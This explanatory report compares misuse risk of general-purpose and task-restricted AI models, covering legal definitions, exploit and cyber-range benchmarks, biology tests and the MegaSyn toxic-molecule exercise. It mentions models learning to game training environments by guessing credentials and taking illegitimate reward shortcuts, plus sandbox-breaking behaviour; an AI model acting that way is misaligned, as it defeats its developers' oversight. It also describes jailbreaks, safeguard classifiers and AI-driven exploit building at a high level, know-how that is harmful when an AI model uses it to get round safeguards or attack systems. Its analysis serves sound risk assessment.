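# Misuse Risk of General-Purpose and Task-Restricted AI Models

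## What makes an AI system general-purpose or task-restricted

A general-purpose AI model is one that its developers trained without a specific task in mind and that can perform many tasks, such as translating letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. The skills that make a model useful can often be misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems able to write working code also help people create malware, and that systems able to summarise scientific papers might help somebody plan an attack.

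One response to misuse risk is to narrow what the AI does. A developer can build a model for a single job, leave hazardous material out of the training data, put a general model inside a product with one function, block certain subjects, or give the strongest version only to people it has vetted. The term "task-restricted system" covers all of these, but they work by quite different mechanisms, and evidence that one works is not evidence about the others.

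### Training for one task, training on broad data

*General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of software that spots faulty components on a production line. Developers might build it with supervised learning, collecting photographs of components, having people label each one sound or faulty, and adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) summarize supervised learning as an intended task, training data that express the task, and the aim of a system that performs it on new inputs. The result is a task-specific model (other writers say "narrow" or "fixed-purpose"). The model in this example can only classify a photographed component as sound or faulty, and anyone who wants it to do something else will usually have to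 build another model.

Self-supervised learning does not require labeled data. Developers hide words in a very large body of text and train the model to fill the gaps. Strictly speaking, this is still supervised learning with one task, as Wang and colleagues note, except that the text supplies both the question and the answer. But filling gaps in a recipe, a contract and a computer program requires different knowledge, and the model uses a single set of parameters for all of them. The usual explanation for how this works is that the model builds an internal representation of words and how they relate, which it can then apply to tasks it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues leave open whether that representation amounts to "meaning", since their argument depends only on its existing and being reusable.

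This is why a prompt can adapt such a model. A prompt is text for the model to continue. If the text describes a task, perhaps with a few worked examples, a good continuation is the answer to the next case. The person has set a new task without changing the model's parameters. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) calls this in-context learning and adds that researchers had not observed it in smaller models trained on less data. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, was an early example. Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed the term "foundation model" for this class in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), credited GPT-3 with "a passable job" on a wide range of tasks, many of which it had not been explicitly trained for, and models have improved greatly since then.

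The important difference for misuse is who picks the task. The fault detector's developer picked its task once, before training, while whoever prompts a language model picks the task each time.

After this first stage, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, sometimes for a single application such as reading radiological images. Wang and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model is still general-purpose, for two reasons. First, fine-tuning preserves the internal representation that gives the model its range. Second, fine-tuning modifies a working model, whereas a task-specific project would start from scratch, so the person doing the fine-tuning need not know how the original was built, and the original developer need not know what the new version is for. This classification does not establish how much of the original range a user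 can still reach after fine-tuning, which has to be measured case by case.

### Where the line falls

The best-known legal definition is in the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of models that meet it. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" regardless of how it is placed on the market, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition mentions self-supervision at scale as a typical feature but does not require it, and it excludes models still in research or prototyping. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this wording unchanged, as shown in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the consolidated text.

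"Significant", "competently" and "wide range" have no numerical definitions, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough threshold. The Commission will ordinarily treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that much computation. Size is an imperfect proxy for generality, since a smaller model can qualify if it is versatile enough and a larger one can fail to qualify if it is not. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as specialisms that may take a large model outside the definition.

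In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) thought the draft's definition might cover methods as simple as linear regression. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under that definition, and another 13% could not tell. Looking for a firmer definition, they examined four tests.

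The first criterion is the number of distinct tasks a system can perform. One proposal suggested a threshold of around ten tasks from an official list, but the count depends on how the list divides tasks. O*NET, a database of occupations, contains 19,500 task statements and treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two tasks, while BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has 213 tasks. Any list also goes out of date, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation can aim to stay just under the threshold.

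Performance is how well the system does those tasks. A crude autocomplete program could in theory produce a complex report, but the report would be terrible. A performance test excludes such programs, but it leads to long arguments over which benchmarks to use and what counts as a pass.

Adaptability is how readily a system takes on a new task when given an instruction or a few examples. A face-recognition system needs an image to work with, and its training limits what else it can recognise, whereas a language model often needs only a sentence of instruction. Of the four tests, this one bears most directly on misuse, because a person with bad intentions brings a task that the developer did not want.

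The last test, emergence, looks for abilities that appear as models grow and that smaller versions lack. Sometimes nobody knows about these abilities until a user happens to try the right input. Developers cannot confine a model to a fixed list of tasks if it has abilities they have not found. Observing emergence can show that a system is general-purpose, but failing to observe it proves little. Uuk and colleagues propose classifying a system as general-purpose if it passes any one of the four tests. They also say the tests work best together, which differs slightly from treating one as enough.

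*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* distinguishes the generality of a system that can do tasks it wasn't trained for from the generality a company gets by bundling many fixed-purpose systems together. For example, a phone that unlocks by face, transcribes speech and sorts photographs does several jobs, but nobody can prompt it to do a new one.

Biological models are hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, two models of biological molecules and genomes, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt a model of protein structure to predict how proteins interact or to design small ring-shaped peptides. That is reasonable if the test is adaptability. But no instruction will get a protein model to write a fraudulent email. It can do many tasks within molecular biology and almost none outside it, so "task-specific" describes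 it better when the concern is misuse.

### Three questions about a restriction

It is much easier to judge whether an AI system is general-purpose or task-restricted by considering separately what the model can do, what the product lets a user ask, and who the user is. Anderljung and Hazell make nearly the same division in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, where they discuss policies on which systems get developed, how people may use them, and who gets access. The first question is about the model, and the other two are about the system around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

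Five cases show how the answers come apart.

| Case | What the model can do | What the product lets a user ask | Who the user is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Tasks in molecular biology, little else | Whatever the model can do | Anyone who obtains it |
| General model trained without some knowledge | Most things, with deliberate gaps | Whatever the model can do | Anyone |
| Shop's chatbot | Everything the general model behind it can do | Questions about products, orders and returns | Any customer |
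| Public model with blocked subjects | Everything | Everything outside the blocked subjects | Anyone |
| Model for vetted users only | Everything | More than the public may ask | People and organisations the developer has approved |

In the top two rows, the limit is in the model itself. The protein model never learned to write prose or code. The second model could have learned the missing material, but its developers removed it from the training data. Bengio and colleagues list removing dangerous knowledge as one of the things data curation can help with. If training went as planned, neither model has a hidden ability for a user to uncover.

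When one company builds a shop's customer-service chatbot on another company's general-purpose model, the chatbot's narrowness comes from the product design, not the model. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, so a chatbot that could only handle returns would not qualify. However, a chatbot designed for one task may still be usable for others. Uuk and colleagues cite *AI Dungeon*, a game whose makers customised GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found prompts that let them use GPT-3's wider abilities for other purposes. This is a single game with an open text box and a model from 2020, so it shows that users can get around such restrictions but gives little indication of how often they do.

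The remaining rows have a real counterpart in which the model is the same in each. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic offered one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards on risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxed some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. The same model also powers Claude Security, a single-purpose product that scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a human to review. Every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, so its narrow function provides much of the protection against misuse that vetting provides for direct access to Mythos 5.1. Because the model is the same, any difference in how much harm people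 can do with these three offerings must come from the product or the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity skills for vetted researchers and partners.

All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, so a product interface or a list of approved customers no longer restricts its use. The second and third questions then matter much less, and whether the model is general-purpose or task-restricted depends almost entirely on what it can do.

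### The vocabulary of misuse

Misuse requires intent. A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine has malfunctioned, which is a serious but separate problem. Intent is also the hardest thing for a model to detect, because many requests are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful applications, and the wording may be identical. A company's security team and an attacker targeting its network will both ask where the flaws in a program are. Developers therefore have to allow some requests on a dual-use subject and block others. Fable 5.1, for instance, will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its safeguards block other cybersecurity requests.

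Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI system than with other available tools. If a model gives someone information about a poison that an ordinary web search would also give them, it provides no uplift. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and another group a baseline, such as the internet without AI, and comparing how the two groups perform.

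A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the model itself. Others are classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests or answers that may be harmful. In the earlier Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers flagged prompts on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and a couple of other subjects. The system then either refused the request or passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user so, which is called a fallback. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, and Anthropic accepts that those on Fable 5.1 will stop some harmless work in exchange for a wider safety margin. Anderljung and Hazell call this general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, a rule against any text about violence also prevents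 a student from analysing a violent novel.

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Getting a product to leave its subject, as the *AI Dungeon* players did, is different because it can be innocent. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before real attackers do. Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1 covers only the attacks people had tried by September 2026, and a more patient attacker may find one.

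The main question is whether generality itself raises the risk of misuse, and how much restriction lowers it. The answer depends on different things in each of the five cases. A protein model may be dangerous within its own specialism, however little it can do elsewhere. A determined person may be able to restore the knowledge missing from a filtered model. The shop's chatbot is only as safe as the barrier between its customers and the model behind it. Evaluating blocks on certain subjects requires measuring both the share of harmful requests they stop and the share of legitimate requests they stop. The effect of vetting depends on whether it keeps the wrong people out and on what those people use instead.

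## How general training produces skills that can do harm

A program that encrypts every file on a disk might be part of a backup tool, or it might be ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays. The code can be almost identical, even though different people own the files and hold the key. Much malware is ordinary software used for a hostile purpose. A model that can write programs to copy files, contact a server and run in the background can therefore do much of what malware requires, even if its training included no examples of attacks. When Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some of the offensive tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

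### How coding skill carries over

Debugging skills are also useful to attackers. A programmer looking for a bug reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it will fail, and tries inputs until it does. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, so searching for one is much the same work. The work differs only after the flaw is found, when a defender writes a repair and an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner does not allow.

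The ability to plan and persist through long tasks is also useful for attacking a network, because the attacker has to learn the layout, get in, move from machine to machine and recover when a step fails. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 partly on its ability to carry out long tasks. Its lead over other Claude models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. In one day at the payments company Stripe, it completed a migration across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months.

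OpenAI's published scores fit this account. Security researchers often test models on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model tuned for programming, scored 76% three months later. The following summer, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described significant advances by the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra in both cybersecurity and agentic coding, in which a model works through programming jobs by itself.

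Coding and hacking skills can improve together across successive models without one causing the other, because the models differ in size, data and training all at once, and their developers may have trained them on security work directly. Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and material generated by other models, but this description doesn't specify how much of the data concerned security. A cleaner experiment would give only one of two copies of a model extra programming practice, then compare how well they carry out attacks. Without that experiment, it is reasonable to infer that coding skill transfers to hacking because the work is similar, but nobody can tell from these scores how much.

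General training can also accidentally teach a model something close to attacking. Developers now train models in practice environments, simulated computers where the model earns a reward for completing a task. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's system card, describes a problem with these environments. Some of them unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, which is a habit more than a skill, and the behavior spread to other settings. When Anthropic audited its computer-use environments, it found that about half either rewarded some form of hacking, which here includes any illegitimate shortcut to the reward, or left openings for it. Earlier models had been unable to find those openings, and Anthropic had not checked again as its models improved. It has removed the faulty environments from future training until it can repair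 them.

### Building exploits from known flaws

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off to find out what the underlying model can do. With them on, the public version does about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8. Three of the four tests give the model a known flaw and measure whether it can build an exploit. In the fourth, OSS-Fuzz, the model also has to find the flaw.

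| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as full success | Full successes by Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier model found in an old version of the browser | Reading a secret and copying it elsewhere | 245 of 250 trials |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the repair for each | Running any code the attacker chooses | 222 of 410 runs |
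| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in real software, with an input that triggers each | Running unauthorized code to read a hidden secret | 264 flaws |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 entry points into fully patched open-source software | Taking control of what the program does next | 17 targets |

Claude Opus 4.6 found crashes in Firefox 147 that fell into 50 categories, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in version 148. Each model tested then had five attempts per category to turn a crash into a working exploit. Opus 5, from Anthropic's less capable line, produced 131 exploits, Mythos 5 produced 221 and Mythos 5.1 produced 245. According to onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, the earlier Opus 4.8 produced 22.

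But the test leaves out much of what a real attacker faces. The model did not have to find the flaws, and it worked on the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox, which isolates code from web pages from the rest of the computer. A real attacker who took over the engine would still have to escape the sandbox.

The 245 exploits may rely on only a few different weaknesses, because the model surveys the crashes and chooses a promising one, and it can choose the same flaws repeatedly. This mattered a great deal in April 2026, when Anthropic ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model. With the two easiest flaws removed, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2% of trials but completed an exploit in only 4.4%, according to hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the results. Mythos 5.1's 98% may also depend heavily on flaws that are easy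 to exploit.

ExploitBench divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 steps and scores each one automatically. When Anthropic let Mythos 5.1 work until it stopped on its own, the model completed 11.80 steps on average. The average rose to 12.61 when an automatic message told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Both tests targeted only Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its usual defenses on, rather than the whole browser.

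Since the model receives the repair along with the flawed program, it can see roughly where the weakness lies. Attackers have the same advantage in the days after a company publishes a security update, when many users have yet to install it. The test therefore resembles a real threat, provided that the model is working the exploit out and not remembering it. The flaws are public and date from after 2023, and a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench. On a version of the benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws, Astra's score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Memory may explain part of that drop, though the replacement flaws could also be harder. A score of 39% still shows substantial skill at attacking software the model cannot have read about.

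ExploitGym is broader, covering ordinary open-source programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Anthropic says researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several other institutions built it, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited 264 flaws, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. He adds that some of the 869 tasks are impossible, so a score of 30% understates how close a model is to the ceiling. Scores could also be too high, because a model sometimes gets in through a different flaw from the intended one and an AI judge decides whether the attempt counts. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that had taken the test.

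### Finding flaws nobody has pointed out

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation uses open-source projects that Google continuously tests for crashes. The model is given an entry point, where it can feed data into the program, but no hint about what might be wrong. It earns the lowest mark for causing a memory error and the highest for taking control of what the program does next.

Mythos 5.1 earned some marks in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%). It earned the top mark on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. The models were about equally good at finding flaws, but the two Mythos models were better than Opus 5 at turning them into something an attacker could use. This kind of improvement raises misuse risk more than better flaw-finding would, because a defender can often repair a flaw without building an exploit for it.

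Seventeen is about 2% of the OSS-Fuzz entry points, whereas the success rate on Firefox was 98%. The gap suggests how much easier the job becomes when someone else supplies a usable flaw, though the tests also differ in other ways. Anthropic also made the OSS-Fuzz test somewhat easier by choosing entry points where inputs were already known to cause crashes. Even a full score on the test does not amount to a complete attack on a real computer.

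Flaw-finding soon improved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. As with ExploitBench, the models may have remembered the answers, because information about these flaws was already public. Mozilla's experience is better evidence, because it involved flaws in a current browser that Mozilla wanted to repair, so the model could not have looked them up. Mozilla's engineers had spent the year using successive Claude models to remove flaws from Firefox, leaving fewer and subtler ones each time. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 still "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1". An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every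 other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit for one program is only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a full attack by having them try to take over simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

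The April tests had no active defenders, no security tools watching the network, and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to AISI's own caveats as reported by The Decoder. An intruder noisy enough to be caught quickly on a well-defended network could therefore have continued its attack in these tests. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small and vulnerable systems once it had access to the network.

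AISI then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

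AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not expect the same help. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is most relevant to generality. Both are general-purpose models, and between Sol and Astra OpenAI improved software engineering, computer use, science and office work as well as cybersecurity. OpenAI offers Astra, the same model that took over Zero Energy, to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and gives tax forms and apartment hunting as examples of its use.

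In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security evaluator Irregular tested the model on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% on medium tasks, up from 15%. Astra therefore failed most medium-difficulty tasks on real products, despite its perfect record on one simulated network.

### How Anthropic rates the risk

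Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to stay inside a network. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to Tier 2 and completes more and more tasks autonomously, but the company has not yet seen novel offensive capabilities from the model.

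Mowshowitz does not believe this and thinks Mythos 5.1 probably belongs in Tier 2, alongside GPT-6 Astra. He also thinks the argument is largely moot, because he believes Anthropic is deploying safeguards as if the model were in Tier 2.

The disagreement is hard to settle with Anthropic's four published tests. Three start from known flaws, which gives a model little chance to show that it can invent anything. None involves staying hidden inside a network that its owners are actively defending. A model could do extremely well on all four and still be in Tier 1, or be in Tier 2 without the tests revealing it. AISI's result with Astra is closer to the evidence needed, since nobody had laid out the route, but it concerns another company's model.

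### A general model against a protein model

One way to test whether general training produces more dangerous skill than specialised training does is to compare the two on a biology task. Adeno-associated viruses do not cause disease, and gene therapies use their outer shells to carry DNA into cells. Changing the shell may improve a therapy or may stop the shell from assembling. Dyno Therapeutics had made and measured many altered shells but had not published them, and Anthropic had its models predict which of 1,000 altered shells would assemble correctly.

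Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but found that, using biological reasoning alone, they did better than protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. The capability is dual-use, because someone who can predict how a viral shell will behave is one step closer to designing a dangerous virus.

This is the best evidence here that skill can arise without specific training. Because Dyno's data were unpublished, the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic also separated the model's own knowledge from its ability to use tools by testing it first with no protein model or training data, then with a protein model to consult, and then with data to train its own. The score was the probability that a model ranks a working shell above a non-working one, so random guessing would earn 0.5. Mythos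 5.1 had the highest score of any model tested when it had to rely on reasoning alone.

The test of Mythos 5.1 was, however, a rather one-sided comparison of general and specialised models. The only specialised model was ESM-2, a protein model that Anthropic describes as applied naively. ESM-2 learned from proteins of all kinds, not from measurements of which viral shells assemble. A model that experts had built or tuned for this kind of shell would have been a stronger comparison, and there was no human score either. Assembly is also the simplest property of a viral shell to predict, and the virus is harmless. The result shows that broad knowledge can make up for a lack of specialised training on one modest task, but it leaves open whether it can do so for the harder steps in making a weapon.

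Another of Dyno's tests did include people. Participants received a set of RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but were not told what the score meant. They had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given this test to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1, a general-purpose model, beat the 90th percentile of these specialists at prediction and the 75th at design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction. But the specialists were working for two or three hours on a well-defined problem, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 much weaker on open-ended problems. It accepted poor framings of a question, produced plans that were too optimistic, and rarely came up with approaches that reviewers considered new. Anthropic therefore judged that it could not replace the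 rare experts whom a novel biological weapon would require.

Scientists also use general and narrow models together. Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled human operators when Anthropic gave it protein-design tools and no human assistance. It chose which part of a protein to target, picked and ran the specialised programs, and recovered when something failed. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. In a separate genomics project, it worked largely unsupervised for more than a week and trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. A general model can therefore add to the danger without outperforming a narrow one, by operating the narrow model for somebody who lacks the expertise or by building a new one.

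### A security model against the general model it came from

In cybersecurity, by contrast, specialized training seems to matter. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which is available only to approved customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities and confirm that they can be exploited. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra at most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse.

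OpenAI excludes refusals from the comparison, so it is claiming a difference in ability. A general model with safeguards will refuse many security tasks and score nothing on them. If those refusals counted, a specialist that agreed to try would look more skilled than it was. OpenAI makes the claim only for "most" tasks, so Astra may be as good or better on some.

The other figures in OpenAI's announcement are less useful for this purpose. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same testing software. Sol is an older general model, so the more than fivefold increase reflects both specialisation and a newer generation. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but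 both are specialised models, so their scores do not show the effect of generality.

A cleaner estimate comes from an earlier pair of models, OpenAI's general GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was built on top of it. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Mythos 5, a general model from a different company, scored 83.8%. The gap was much wider on ExploitGym, where the model has to build the exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. Specialising therefore added about 4 percentage points in reproducing vulnerabilities, which the general model already did well, and almost 14 in building exploits,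 a more dangerous skill at which it was weaker.

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, higher than the 32.1% OpenAI later reported for its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer specialist model may have been worse, but more likely OpenAI had changed how it ran the test. It is reasonably safe to compare scores within one announcement, but not across announcements or with Anthropic's count of 264 flaws.

OpenAI's results show that focused training makes a strong general model better at attacking software. They do not show that a narrow model beats a broad one, because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training in security. It starts with everything Astra learned about programming, operating systems and long tasks, and by Wang and colleagues' reasoning about fine-tuning, it is still a general-purpose model. Testing whether breadth itself matters would require a third model, trained from the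 start on security and little else, and neither of OpenAI's pairs includes one.

So far, most of the skill appears to come from general training, with specialisation adding to it. GPT-5.5 could already exploit about a quarter of ExploitGym's flaws before OpenAI made a security version. But specialisation adds enough to matter. A model intended for one field can be more dangerous in that field than the general model it came from, which runs against the idea that a narrower purpose makes a model safer. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cybersecurity capabilities as Critical under its own framework, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber.

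## Harm from models built for one task

Drug-discovery software is a better test than GPT-6 Cyber of whether a model can be dangerous without general training. It proposes molecules that might work as medicines, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. If a narrow purpose made a model safe, this software should be safe.

### The drug-discovery exercise

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases, to speak about how someone might misuse AI built for drug discovery. The company's scientists admitted that "the thought had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

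The company's software, MegaSyn, generates molecules and scores each one on its predicted effects. Toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score, but for a demonstration the team made it raise the score. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, the software produced 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

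Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, found the process eerily like an ordinary working day. The company had already used MegaSyn to design possible medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease. Software that designs safe drugs needs some measure of how poisonous a molecule is, and the same measure can be used to design poisonous molecules. Restricting the model to drug design therefore did not remove the hazard.

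At the end, though, the team had only a list of predictions. Urbina and the chief executive, Sean Ekins, were uneasy about having run the program at all, and they decided not to refine the list or to make or test anything on it. King's College London describes the 40,000 molecules as "highly toxic", but a software score can't establish that. Some may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The appearance of VX suggests that the software was searching among the right kinds of molecules, but chemists have known about VX since the 1950s, so its inclusion gives an attacker no new information.

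Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up a weapons programme. Both views can be right, because the exercise showed that experts who already own the software can generate candidates easily. It did not test production or show what an outsider could have done with MegaSyn.

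The team published its account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Several of its proposed remedies would restrict access, such as vetting people before they can use these models and offering the models through an interface that limits what users can request. Restricting access makes sense for a model that has no unneeded abilities to remove.

### More people, or worse harm

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gave a reason why a narrow model might be more dangerous than a general one in some hands. He argued that language models such as GPT-4 mainly increase the number of people able to do harm that experts could already do. They gather scattered knowledge, explain it at a beginner's level and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. He used the term "biological design tools" for systems that learn from biological data and help design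 proteins or other biological agents. These tools, he argued, mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst harm that anybody could do.

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach existing capabilities |
| With design tools | Capable groups can do worse harm than before | More people can reach the higher ceiling |

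Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, put a virologist with a doctorate in charge of its biological weapons program. The program still failed, partly because he could not get laboratory work to succeed even with the relevant protocols. Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped him. A design tool would probably have helped less, since a better design is of little use to a group that cannot produce an existing one. The United States did develop biological weapons in the 1960s, but left them out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Design tools that made such weapons more predictable could make them more attractive to a state that already has the laboratories.

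Sandbrink described these risks as largely speculative. The design tools of 2023 could handle only fairly simple proteins with a single function, and he expected that designing a dangerous pathogen would take considerable skill, time and money even with AI. He also expected the division between language models and design tools to become less clear. Design tools would lower barriers too if their designs began to work without laboratory testing, and language models might one day outperform the specialised tools at design. The virus-shell comparison is perhaps an early sign of the latter.

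### How many design tools there are, and who can get them

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of AI-enabled biological tools in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation of the results, reports that they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. The researchers then assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of these as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source.

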